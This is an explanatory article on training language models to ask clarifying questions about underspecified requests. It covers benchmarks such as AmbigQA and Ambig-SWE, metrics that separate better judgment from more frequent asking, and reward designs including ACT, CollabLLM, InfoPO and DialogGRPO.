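# Do language models trained to ask clarifying questions still ask in unfamiliar kinds of task?

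## What is a clarifying question, and what would it mean for the habit to transfer?

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks to find out what the user wants before it answers or acts. For example, a travel agent who hears "get me to Paris on Friday" asks whether the customer wants a flight or a train. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly pick an interpretation and proceed without asking. Researchers can train them to ask, often using only one kind of task, such as trivia questions with more than one right answer. A model trained on trivia may not ask when a user gives it a software bug or a spreadsheet.

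The trivia question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", typed into Google, has two correct answers, even though it looks complete. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives both the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release on 16 November. More than half of the search questions examined in the paper had several defensible answers, and the annotators often discovered this only after reading a few Wikipedia pages.

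Suppose a developer tells a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) that "dates come out wrong in the exported report" and asks for a fix. A fuller bug report would include the error message, the lines of code that trigger it and the expected result. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real reports from open-source projects into vague ones like this.

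Suppose a manager sends an agent a table of customers and asks it to "predict churn", meaning which customers will leave. One column marks cancelled contracts and another marks customers who have bought nothing for ninety days. The agent can build a respectable predictor of either. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) built 51 tasks like this in *Ambig-DS*. In one, about bicycle rentals, they renamed the column to predict "val_1", added a decoy "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction from "predict count" to "predict value". An agent that picks the decoy still delivers a program that runs and a file that passes every format check, so the user has no reason to suspect a mistake.

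All of these requests are underspecified, meaning that each leaves out, or leaves open to several readings, something that changes what a correct response would be. Every request also leaves out many details that nobody needs, and those omissions don't make it underspecified. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested which omissions matter by deleting pieces of information from tasks in a simulated software company and running agents on what remained. Of 233 shortened tasks, the agents failed 146 every time, had mixed results on 54, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 15. The remaining 18 had become different tasks. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

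### What can be wrong with a request

The most common problem is probably a missing detail. The user's aim is clear, but the request leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, as when someone asks for a laptop recommendation without mentioning budget or use. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) made medical examples by removing such details, reducing a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain to "a patient" with chest pain. A vague bug report is another example. Sometimes the detail is missing from the material the user provides, not from the user's own wording. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer as they stand, separates these cases into underspecified context and underspecified intent. The difference matters in practice because a student who copies out a textbook problem with a number missing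 may not have the number either, so asking for it wouldn't help.

A request can also have several possible readings even when no word is missing. The Harry Potter question and the churn table are examples. In a sample of 100 questions, Min and colleagues found that the uncertainty was about which event the user meant in 39 percent and about which person or thing in 23 percent (two American football players are called Clay Matthews). Pu and colleagues treat such requests separately from those with a missing detail, because a model that guesses which reading is meant will satisfy some of its users, while one that guesses a missing detail may satisfy nobody.

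A goal is unclear when the user has not conveyed what kind of help they want. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, give the example "help me work on this text", which might be a request for a translation or a summary.

Requests with a false premise differ from the other cases because the right response is usually a correction and only sometimes a question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", where a good reply either declines to answer or points out the mistake. Asking what the user wants would not make the premise true. Research on clarifying questions still includes false premises because in both cases something about the request should stop the model from answering straight away, and because some researchers, including Zhao and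 colleagues, train models on both.

These kinds overlap, and other papers divide them differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints on what an agent may do, and then by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses a more linguistic scheme, which separates missing components, unclear references, and words that have a clear meaning but no clear standard, such as "richest", which could refer to revenue or the owner's fortune. Wording also matters. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to spot.

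### Four skills

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divide the handling of an underspecified request into three steps: noticing that details are missing, asking targeted questions to get them, and using the answers. Deciding whether a question is worth asking is a useful fourth step to add after the first, because a model can notice that details are missing and reasonably choose not to ask.

The decision about cost has a simple mathematical form. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, describe it through expected regret, which is how much one stands to lose, on average, by acting on the best guess now instead of acting with full information:

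expected regret = sum over possible goals of (probability of the goal) × (payoff of the best action for that goal − payoff of the action chosen)

Suppose the agent with the churn table assigns a 60 percent probability to the manager meaning cancelled contracts, and building the wrong predictor would waste ten hours. Acting now has an expected regret of 0.4 × 10, or four hours. If asking means waiting half an hour, the agent should ask. At 97 percent, the expected regret falls to 18 minutes, which is less than the wait, so the agent should act without asking.

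People behave roughly this way. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 120 participants imagine instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rate how likely they were to take various actions. Participants rated asking a clarifying question about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when they had some doubt about what to do than when they had none. More doubt did not raise the rating again, and making a mistake more serious raised it by a smaller amount. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking when an agent is in the middle of a long job: it interrupts a person, delays the work, and reduces the user's trust if done too often.

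A model can also respond honestly to an unclear request by stating an assumption and proceeding, giving a conditional answer ("if you mean cancelled contracts, then..."), or declining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks questions and conditional answers above a bare refusal, and penalizes only unsupported definite answers. Because a model has these alternatives, its failure to ask is only weak evidence that it didn't notice the problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents given vague queries, therefore separates agents that state an assumption and proceed from agents that show no sign of having noticed the problem.

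Each skill can change without the others changing, and there is some direct evidence of this. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the model Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still went on to invent an answer more than two times in five. Li and Gu then trained it for ten small steps on a single problem, which asks the price of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the opening minutes. On new problems in mathematics, history and science, the share of unanswerable ones that the model properly declined rose from 47 to 86 percent. Missing premises could be detected from the model's internal activity about as well as before, so the training changed the model's decision about whether to answer. The model learned only to decline, and had no user to ask, so the result bears on only the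 first two skills.

Choosing what to ask is also separable from deciding to ask. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues instructed the model Qwen3.5-27B to seek missing information, it asked questions on 38.4 percent of requests with an unclear goal, up from 1.6 percent. But it recovered only 0.22 pieces of hidden information per round of questioning, compared with 0.76 after the researchers' own training method.

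A model can ask a question and then fail to use the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed Qwen 3 Coder getting the location of the file to repair from the user, then searching the code for it anyway. It fixed 52 percent of the bugs for which it had obtained the location and 55 percent of the others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60 percent with the location and 38 percent without it. The bugs differed between groups, so these figures are only suggestive, but the logs clearly show Qwen's rigid behavior.

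A model trained to ask clarifying questions about trivia might therefore get better at noticing missing information in coding requests but never ask for it. It might also ask constantly but about the wrong things, such as which year the user means, when it needs the error message.

### Why models answer at once

In ordinary training, a human rater, or a program standing in for one, sees a request and some candidate replies and marks the best. A full answer looks more useful than a question, even if it rests on a guess, because a question's benefit comes a turn later, which the rater never sees. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this is why models guess instead of asking, after two leading models each assumed a meaning of "football" without checking. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation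 in *CollabLLM*. Evidence from later models is consistent with it. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant, over half lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked about fewer than 11 percent of those. Larger models were not clearly better. This doesn't prove that training is the cause, but it makes lack of ability a less likely one.

Researchers use three main methods to change the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example conversations in which the assistant asks clarifying questions. Preference training uses pairs of responses with one marked as better, such as a good question over an answer that presumes too much. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

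All three need someone to answer the model's questions, and people are slow and expensive. Most researchers therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that is given the full request and answers questions from the model under test. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user is given the complete bug report, and if the agent asks for something the report does not contain, it replies that it does not have that information.

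### How far is a new task from the old one?

In this field, transfer means a change in behavior on tasks that were not in the training data, compared with the same model before training. The comparison is essential because a model that asks sensible questions about bug reports after being trained on trivia may have asked them before training too.

Psychologists have argued about transfer in human learners for over a century. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of that research, attributed the lack of progress to a failure to specify how the new situation differed from the old, and proposed nine dimensions for describing the difference. Six seem to be enough for clarifying questions.

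| What can differ | In training, for example | In the new task, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Films | Medicine |
| Kind of gap | Several possible readings | A missing detail |
| Form of output | A short factual answer | A code change or a trained predictor |
| Means of asking | Plain text in a chat | A call to a special tool |
| Length of the task | One question and one answer | Dozens or hundreds of actions |
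| User | A cooperative simulated user | A busy person who half-answers |

The kind of gap should have its own row. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports on simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a question is answerable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set whose problems were unanswerable for the same reason. Detectors trained on questions that nobody knows the answer to scored near chance, 0.46 to 0.57, on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems. These results don't show whether a model would ask the user a question, but if a model represents different kinds of gap differently, training it to ask about one kind may not lead it to ask about the others.

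The means of asking can also change between tasks, though this is easier to overlook. An agent runs in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and a way to reach the user. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses on the same underspecified tasks. The agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in each of the other three. Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of that one harness. A model that has learned to ask questions in chat may need to learn separately that it can pause a job and call a tool to ask the user.

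Near transfer is transfer to new subject matter in the same kind of task, such as from questions about films to questions about history. Far transfer is transfer to a new kind of task, a new kind of missing information or a new interface. A change of user can accompany either, and even an exchange about a familiar trivia question may go differently with a real person.

By this measure, the churn table is far from the Harry Potter question. They share the same kind of gap, since each request has several possible readings, but they differ in the output, the length of the job and probably the means of asking. The vague bug report differs in the kind of gap as well. If a model trained on trivia asked about the two columns but not about the bug, the kind of gap would be an obvious possible cause, though the model might also not ask because a coding agent can search the whole repository first.

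## How can one tell better judgment from more frequent asking?

Suppose a model trained on trivia starts asking about vague bug reports. It may have learned to recognize when a report lacks something, or it may now ask about every report it gets. To find out which, researchers have to give it complete reports as well and count two things. The ask rate is the share of underspecified requests on which the model asks a clarifying question. The false-ask rate is the share of complete requests on which it asks anyway. The difference measures discrimination, which is how well the model's asking separates the two kinds of request:

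discrimination = ask rate − false-ask rate

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J and use it to judge medical tests, which should come back positive for ill people and negative for healthy ones. A model scores 100 points if it asks exactly when it should, and zero if it asks equally often whether or not it should, as a model that always asks does.

A hypothetical model asks clarifying questions on 10 percent of vague requests and 5 percent of complete ones. One training method raises those rates to 60 and 55 percent, and another raises them to 60 and 10 percent. Both make the model ask about vague requests six times as often. But the first leaves its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, at 5 points, while the second raises it to 50, so only the second has taught the model to recognize gaps.

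Real models sometimes end up like the 60/55 model. Zhang, Bao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B an instruction that got it to ask on 38.4 percent of requests with an unclear goal, but the instruction also raised its false-ask rate from 1.6 to 42.8 percent. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), who call discrimination "selectivity" in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, let a smaller model choose whether to answer questions about financial tables or ask for clarification. It asked on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones.

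### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains how a model can ask more without judging better. Each request gives the model some amount of evidence that something is missing, and the model asks when the evidence exceeds its asking threshold. Vague requests produce more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the ask rate and the false-ask rate together. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime", and the threshold's is c:

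d′ = z(ask rate) − z(false-ask rate)

c = −½ × [z(ask rate) + z(false-ask rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A high c means the model is reluctant to ask. The invented model starts with a d′ of 0.36 and a c of 1.46. The 60/10 model has a d′ of 1.53, and the 60/55 model has a d′ of only 0.13. The d′ of the 60/55 model fell although its discrimination stayed at 5 points, because a 5-point gap is a smaller difference in z near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

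Lowering the threshold for asking can also raise discrimination by itself. If the invented model had kept its d′ of 0.36 but had a lower threshold, it could have reached an ask rate of 60 percent with a false-ask rate of 46 percent. Its discrimination would have risen from 5 to 14 points with no improvement in recognition, but no threshold would have raised it to 50 points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, deliberately produced a change of this kind. They showed models a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room, and asked whether using the tool was wise. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could make it more likely to say yes. They then trained four models to answer this way without the added pattern. The models' thresholds for acting fell, with no significant change in sensitivity. The shift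 also appeared on six other tests, one of which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve. Where a model's threshold had started too high, the average of its scores on the two kinds of item rose by up to six points, equivalent to twelve points of discrimination. On the original questions, most of the shift was just a preference for the word "yes", although a smaller change appeared on tests with no yes-or-no answer.

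So a threshold can transfer to new tasks even when better recognition may not. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the models on correct answers, sensitivity rose on new questions of the same type. On the outside tests, it rose in some cases and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes just as large.

The theory fits language models only roughly. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested its main assumption, that pushing a model toward one answer moves the threshold without changing d′. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where no rate was at an extreme, but d′ also moved reliably in 3 of them. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgment has changed.

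A more practical problem with d′ is that z is infinite at rates of 0 and 100 percent. Li, Wu and Meng instructed one model to answer everything directly and another to ask every time, and both obeyed. For both, d′ is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, while discrimination is correctly zero. If only the false-ask rate is zero, d′ is infinite whether the model asks on 30 percent of vague requests or on 94 percent. A common correction adds half an ask to each count and one request to each total, but the result then depends on the size of the test. A false-ask rate of zero contributes 2.3 to d′ with 50 complete requests and 3.1 with 500. Discrimination is the safer main measure, provided the two rates are reported with it.

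### Why F1 depends on the mix of requests

Many papers report precision or F1 instead. Precision is the share of the requests a model asks about that really are underspecified. F1 combines precision with the ask rate. If p is the share of underspecified requests in the test set, then:

precision = p × ask rate / [p × ask rate + (1 − p) × false-ask rate]

F1 = 2 × precision × ask rate / (precision + ask rate)

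Both depend on p, which is a choice of the test's makers. In two of Li, Wu and Meng's datasets, 16 and 79 percent of the questions are ambiguous. The invented models would score as follows on such tests:

| Ask rate / false-ask rate | Discrimination | d′ | F1 if 16% are ambiguous | F1 if 79% are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 (before training) | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 60 / 55 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
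| 60 / 10 | 50 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 100 / 100 (always asks) | 0 | undefined | 0.28 | 0.88 |

On the mostly ambiguous test, the model that always asks scores higher than the one that has learned to recognize gaps. The 60/55 model has a precision of 80 percent there, but picking requests at random would give 79. A reader should compare precision with p, and F1 with 2p/(1 + p), which is what always asking scores. Knowing which dataset was used isn't enough to determine p. Li, Wu and Meng give the 79 percent figure for AmbigNQ, the data behind *AmbigQA*, but only about half the questions in the development set that Min and colleagues published have several answers.

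Plain accuracy depends on the mix in the same way but is more informative than the ask rate alone. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several ways of getting agents to ask and found that methods with similar ask rates could differ substantially in how often they made the right decision.

When a paper gives the ask rate and F1 but leaves out the false-ask rate, one can solve for it:

false-ask rate = p/(1 − p) × (2 × ask rate/F1 − ask rate − 1)

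For example, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma3-27B on their own conversations and tested it on the *AmbigQA* development set, where its ask rate was 34.4 percent and its F1 was 44.7 percent. With p at 0.51, the false-ask rate is about 20 percent and discrimination is about 14 points. The method is unreliable when a model rarely asks. Before training, the same model had an ask rate of 1.1 percent and an F1 of 2.2 percent, for which the formula gives a slightly negative false-ask rate, which is impossible. After allowing for rounding, any rate from 0 to 6 percent is consistent with the figures.

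### What happens after the decision to ask

A model can ask at the right moment and still ask something useless. Coverage is meant to catch this by measuring how much of the missing information the model obtains before it answers, but benchmarks define it differently. Zhao and colleagues count a task as covered only if the model obtains every missing item. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test for coding agents, uses the fraction of missing technical details that the agent recovers. A model that obtains three of four missing details scores zero on that task under the first definition and 75 percent under the second. Zhang and colleagues compare the final answer with the full list of what the user wanted, so a model can get credit for details already in the request and for lucky guesses. By that measure, the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.49 out of 1 on requests with an unclear goal,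 although it almost never asked about the goal.

Information gained per question is a measure of efficiency. Zhang and colleagues count the hidden pieces of information recovered per round of questioning, but only in conversations where the model asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 0.80 pieces per round on their vaguest requests, exactly as many as a model they had fine-tuned to ask. But Gemini asked in 9 conversations out of 250, and the fine-tuned model in 214. Li, Wu and Meng instead look at how much the user's reply helps a separate, unchanging model predict the right answer:

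information gain = log(probability of the right answer with the reply) − log(probability without it)

If a reply raises that probability from 10 to 40 percent, the gain is 1.4 in natural log units. The gain is roughly zero if the reply only repeats the request.

Redundant questions count against a model. Zhao and colleagues define these as questions asked after the model has everything it needs. Pu and colleagues flag repeated questions separately from questions about things the task plainly states. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines relevance and completeness in one score, Ask-F1. Its precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and its recall is the share of gaps addressed. An agent that fills every gap by asking fifty questions gets a low score. Zhang and colleagues' "Ask F1" scores the decision to ask or answer, so the two scores are not comparable.

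Users care most about success at the task, but success also reflects general ability. On Zhao and colleagues' requests with missing details, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57 percent correctly, although it obtained all the missing information in only 12 percent of the cases where it answered. It presumably guessed well. Stoisser and colleagues account for this by running each task three times: complete, ambiguous, and ambiguous with a chance to ask. When the column to predict was unclear, Claude Haiku 4.5's average score fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and the chance to ask brought it back to 0.52, recovering 0.20 of the 0.24 lost.

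### What a sound test of transfer needs

Transfer is a change in behavior, so the test has to include the same model before training, with the same prompt and harness. *Represented but misread* concludes that the threshold depends on both the model and its prompt, so changing the prompt and the training at once would mix their effects. Some papers use "transfer" in another sense. Li, Wu and Meng report that their method transfers across datasets, but they trained a fresh model on each one. Their result shows that the method works on different datasets, but not that a trained model asks in unfamiliar tasks.

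The comparison should also include the untrained model with an instruction to ask when something is missing. An instruction is easy to add, and if it works as well as training, the training has added little. Several wordings should be tested, because a badly chosen prompt makes training look better than it is. Stoisser and colleagues found that, with a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94 percent of the tasks with an unclear target column and on none of the complete ones. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5 percent of tasks that didn't say how the result would be scored.

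A benchmark needs complete requests to distinguish better judgment from more frequent asking, and not every benchmark has them. All 2,250 tasks in *ClarEval* are ambiguous, so an agent that always asks is not penalized for unneeded questions. The best complete requests are worded much like the vague ones they are paired with. Zhang and colleagues' vaguest requests typically keep only 5 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model might do well on them just by asking whenever a request is short. Such a shortcut would fail on Dong and colleagues' humidifier questions, where the wording barely changes between the dry room and the wet one.

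The test also needs enough requests of both kinds. Zhao and colleagues tested their trained model on IN3, a collection of clear and vague instructions for agents, and it answered 62.5 percent of the clear ones directly. All the shares they report for clear instructions are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably eight, and the model asked about three. That is a false-ask rate of 37.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 76 percent. The untrained model had asked about none, but if training had no systematic effect and three decisions happened to change, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues' trained model asked on 5.2 percent of 250 complete requests, which gives a much narrower interval of about 3 to 9 percent. Discrimination is the difference between the two rates, so it has the uncertainty of both. With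 100 requests of each kind, the 60/55 model's 5 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Finally, the test set should come from a different process than the training set. Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematics and medical questions and tested partly on new subjects, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. But they made the training and test requests the same way, by having a language model remove or blur critical details. A model could learn to spot traces of that editing, which real users don't leave. IN3 and the mathematics problems from another benchmark, QuestBench, are better evidence because other researchers wrote them. However, Zhao and colleagues converted the problems to their own format and used the same judge model as in training.

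## How are models trained to ask?

A clarifying question helps only in later turns, so researchers have to decide what makes one good before they can reward it. They have used several criteria: whether the assistant in a recorded conversation asked a question at that point, whether the conversation ends well, whether the question covers something on a checklist, whether the agent learns something from the reply, and whether the agent does better than it would have without asking.

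The choice of reward matters for transfer to new tasks. A reward based on an answer key for financial tables can't be computed for software repair. A reward that takes the same form in every task is easier to extend, but it doesn't guarantee transfer, because the model still practices on particular tasks.

### Pairs of asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use preference training on pairs of responses, one of which asks a clarifying question while the other answers. Their method, ACT, starts from recorded conversations in which every assistant turn is labelled "clarify" or "answer". The recorded turn becomes the winning response, and a large model, Gemini Ultra, writes a losing response that takes the opposite action. For example, if a user looking at a company's accounts asked how much revenue changed, without saying between which years, and the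 recorded assistant asked which years, that question wins over an immediate answer. Where the recorded assistant answered, its answer wins over a needless question.

Training then lowers this quantity, the loss of a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − log(p(loser) / p₀(loser))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a response, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the losing response to the winning one.

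In fixed pairs, another model wrote the losing response, so the model in training may be learning to avoid a sentence it would never have produced. ACT therefore has the model write its own response to each turn, and a classifier checks whether that response asks or answers. If the model took the wrong action, its response replaces the losing one in the pair. If it took the right action, a simulated user replies to any question and the conversation continues until the model answers. If the final answer is close enough to the correct one, the whole exchange becomes the new winning response. Otherwise it becomes the new losing response, even if the model asked a question at the right time.

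ACT's advantage was largest when training data were scarce. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, and scored its choices between asking and answering by F1, averaged over the two actions. With 50 training examples, ACT scored 82, imitation of the recorded conversations scored 69, and DPO on fixed pairs scored 59. With 250 examples, the three methods scored within three points of each other.

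ACT is probably the most closely tied to its training task of the methods here. Its labels reflect one set of annotators' judgments about when to ask a question. The check on the final answer also changes with the task. It measures overlap in words and numbers for PACIFIC, similarity of meaning for reading comprehension, and whether the results match for database queries.

### Judging a question by what follows

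Zhang, Knox and Choi use trivia questions for which annotators have collected several correct answers, and treat each answer as the one a different simulated user expects. They score a response by the share of these users who get the answer they expect, so they don't need labels for when to ask.

For example, two users might ask when the Harry Potter film was released, one meaning the London premiere and the other the general release. Answering "16 November 2001" scores 0.5 because it satisfies only one of them. Asking "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" scores 1 if the model then gives each user the right date. Asking "Do you mean the first film?" scores 0.5 because both users give the same reply, so the model gives them the same date. The researchers break ties in favor of answering directly, so the direct answer ranks above the question about the first film.

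The tie rule also favors the direct answer when a question has only one correct answer and the model can give it at once, because asking can at best tie. If the model doesn't know either of the two dates, both responses score zero and the direct answer wins again. The labels therefore depend on whether the model can use a reply to answer correctly, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous.

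Three base models trained with these labels scored 4 to 5 percent higher on final answers than with ordinary preference labels. A version trained to choose between asking and answering chose correctly about 3 percent more often than with existing methods. These gains are modest, and the method needs a short list of acceptable answers for every request. The customer table from the first section would meet that requirement, because each of its two columns is one a user might mean, but a vague bug report has no such list of intended repairs.

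CollabLLM looks further ahead. Wu and colleagues give each response a "multiturn-aware reward", which is the average score of the conversations that might follow it:

MR(m | h, g) = average over simulated continuations f of R(h + m + f | g)

In this formula m is the response, h the conversation so far and g the user's goal. A simulated user who has the goal continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and R scores each complete conversation:

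R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score is similarity to a target article in document editing, the share of tests passed in coding, and correctness in mathematics. The second term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, with a rate set by λ and a maximum of 1. The third is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement. Wu and colleagues used these rewards to select conversations for the model to imitate, to build preference pairs, and to carry out reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only the immediate response, the document-editing model did worse on all three parts of the score.

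CollabLLM's reward combines a task score, which changes between tasks, with a more general part that rewards engagement and brevity but doesn't specifically reward finding out what is missing. A suggestion such as adding an anecdote to an article can score as high for engagement as a clarifying question. In document editing, the best-rated version of the model doubled its interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100, while similarity to the target article rose from 32.2 to 36.8. Instructing the model to be proactive had already raised those figures to 62 and 35.0. Training therefore mostly improved interactivity, which the judge scores directly, and a livelier manner might be what carries over to other tasks.

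### Checking questions against a list

When Zhao and colleagues have a language model remove details from a complete question, it also writes a list of what it removed. During training, a judge model with access to the list and the original question checks which items each clarifying question asks about. The rewards are as follows:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2 |
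| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Still asks | −2 |

For the patient with chest pain, the list includes age, medical history, sudden onset and the details of the heart trace. "Can you tell me more?" would probably score −0.8 because it mentions none of these. "How old is the patient?" scores 0.8, and a question about all four scores 1. Asking about one relevant item instead of none therefore adds 1.6 points, while asking about all four instead of one adds only 0.2. The intermediate rewards thus train the model much more strongly to ask something relevant than to ask about everything relevant, although the reward for a correct final answer also encourages it to collect the rest.

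Training proceeds by group comparison, a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) that most of the remaining approaches also use in some form. The model attempts the same request several times, eight in this case, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

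The numerical rewards are the same for every task, but each request needs its own list and a known correct answer. Zhao and colleagues produced these automatically from mathematics and medical examination questions, and someone could do the same for other subjects. Quality is a moderate concern. In an audit of 50 requests, 45 had complete or nearly complete lists. Three judge models agreed on whether a final answer was correct in 96 to 98 percent of cases, but on the intermediate assessments in only 60 to 80 percent, so the rewards for questions are noisier than the rewards for answers.

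The researchers also trained the model to imitate conversations from the same pipeline. On their own test, it then obtained all the missing information about 58 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent with reinforcement learning and 21 percent before either kind of training. But its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, was 0.53 before training, 0.25 with imitation and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. These results come from one run of each method, but the drop with imitation is large enough to explain why the researchers preferred reinforcement learning.

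### Rewarding what a reply reveals

Group comparison fails when every attempt gets the same result, because all the advantages are zero. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, found this in 76 percent of groups early in the training of one model on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks with simulated customers. An agent that asks the right question but then mishandles a booking gets no credit for the question.

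InfoPO gives credit for each turn by measuring how much the reply changes what the agent does next:

information reward = average over the words of the next action of [log p(word | history, reply) − log p(word | history, no reply)]

The "words" are really tokens. Suppose the user replies "I have to be there by 3 p.m." and the agent then searches for flights arriving before 3. The model scores the text of that search twice, once with the reply in its context and once with "No information found" in its place. If the average log-probability is −0.2 with the reply and −1.5 without it, the question's score is the difference, 1.3. The agent doesn't have to repeat the conversation, so training with the extra scoring took only about 1.6 times as long on average.

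The full method adds this to the task reward:

advantage = task advantage + β × sigmoid(−s / T) × information advantage

Here s is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group, and T sets how quickly the weight on information falls as s grows. The weight is greatest when all attempts earn the same reward, and it approaches zero when some attempts score much higher than others.

Kong and colleagues also prove that some information is necessary for success. If the user has one of M equally likely goals and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ, then

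total expected information reward ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ × log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). With two goals and an error rate of 10 percent, the minimum is 0.37. The proof concerns an idealized version of the reward, which averages over possible replies where the practical one inserts a fixed phrase.

Rewarding information alone isn't enough, however. When Kong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without the task reward, its average score across three benchmarks was 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326. The full method reached 0.481. A model rewarded only for information could also learn to ask broad questions that bring long replies. With the full method, 59 percent of the turns with the highest information rewards were targeted questions and only 12 percent were generic ones. Generic questions became much more frequent when the researchers held the weight on the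 information reward constant.

The information term is general in form because it needs no answer key and applies to any kind of feedback. If an agent searches a database and acts on what it finds, the search earns credit just as a question to the user would. This suits agents that have to both search and ask, but a model trained this way could learn to gather information without learning when the user is the right source.

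Zhang, Bao and colleagues count information more literally. Their method, DialogGRPO, builds a graph of the possible conversations before training starts. In one example, a user types "Palo Alto Japanese food" and wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person, with a private room. At each point in the conversation, a strong language model that can see these hidden details proposes several questions. A simulated user replies, and the program records which details each reply reveals. Conversations that reveal the same details share a single point in the graph, whatever order the questions came in.

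Each question on the graph gets a reward with two parts:

reward = lookahead value + α × min(details gained, cap)

The lookahead value at a point in a conversation is the average score of conversations that continue from that point. The score is the F1 of the final answer against everything the user wanted, minus a penalty λ for every turn. A question that gains nothing receives the average lookahead value at that point minus λ, since it wastes a turn.

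Suppose α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. A question about both area and occasion gains two details and has a lookahead value of 0.70, so it scores 0.90. A question about budget gains one detail and has a lookahead value of 0.60, so it scores 0.70. A question about favorite fish gains no details and has a lookahead value of 0.65, so it scores 0.60 after λ is subtracted. The group comparison turns these scores into advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. Training then has the model imitate all three questions, with weights that grow exponentially with the advantage, here about 3.8, 0.8 and 0.3.

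DialogGRPO is therefore closer to selective imitation than to learning by trial and error, and the model never talks to a simulated user during training. Simple imitation of the best conversations produced most of the improvement in discrimination. On Zhang, Bao and colleagues' own test, the untrained model had a discrimination of zero. Imitation raised it to about 76 points, with an ask rate of 82.0 percent on requests with an unclear goal and a false-ask rate of 6.4 percent. DialogGRPO raised it to about 83 points, with rates of 88.4 and 5.2 percent. Removing the lookahead value mainly made the final answers less complete, and removing the count of details mainly reduced how much information each question recovered.

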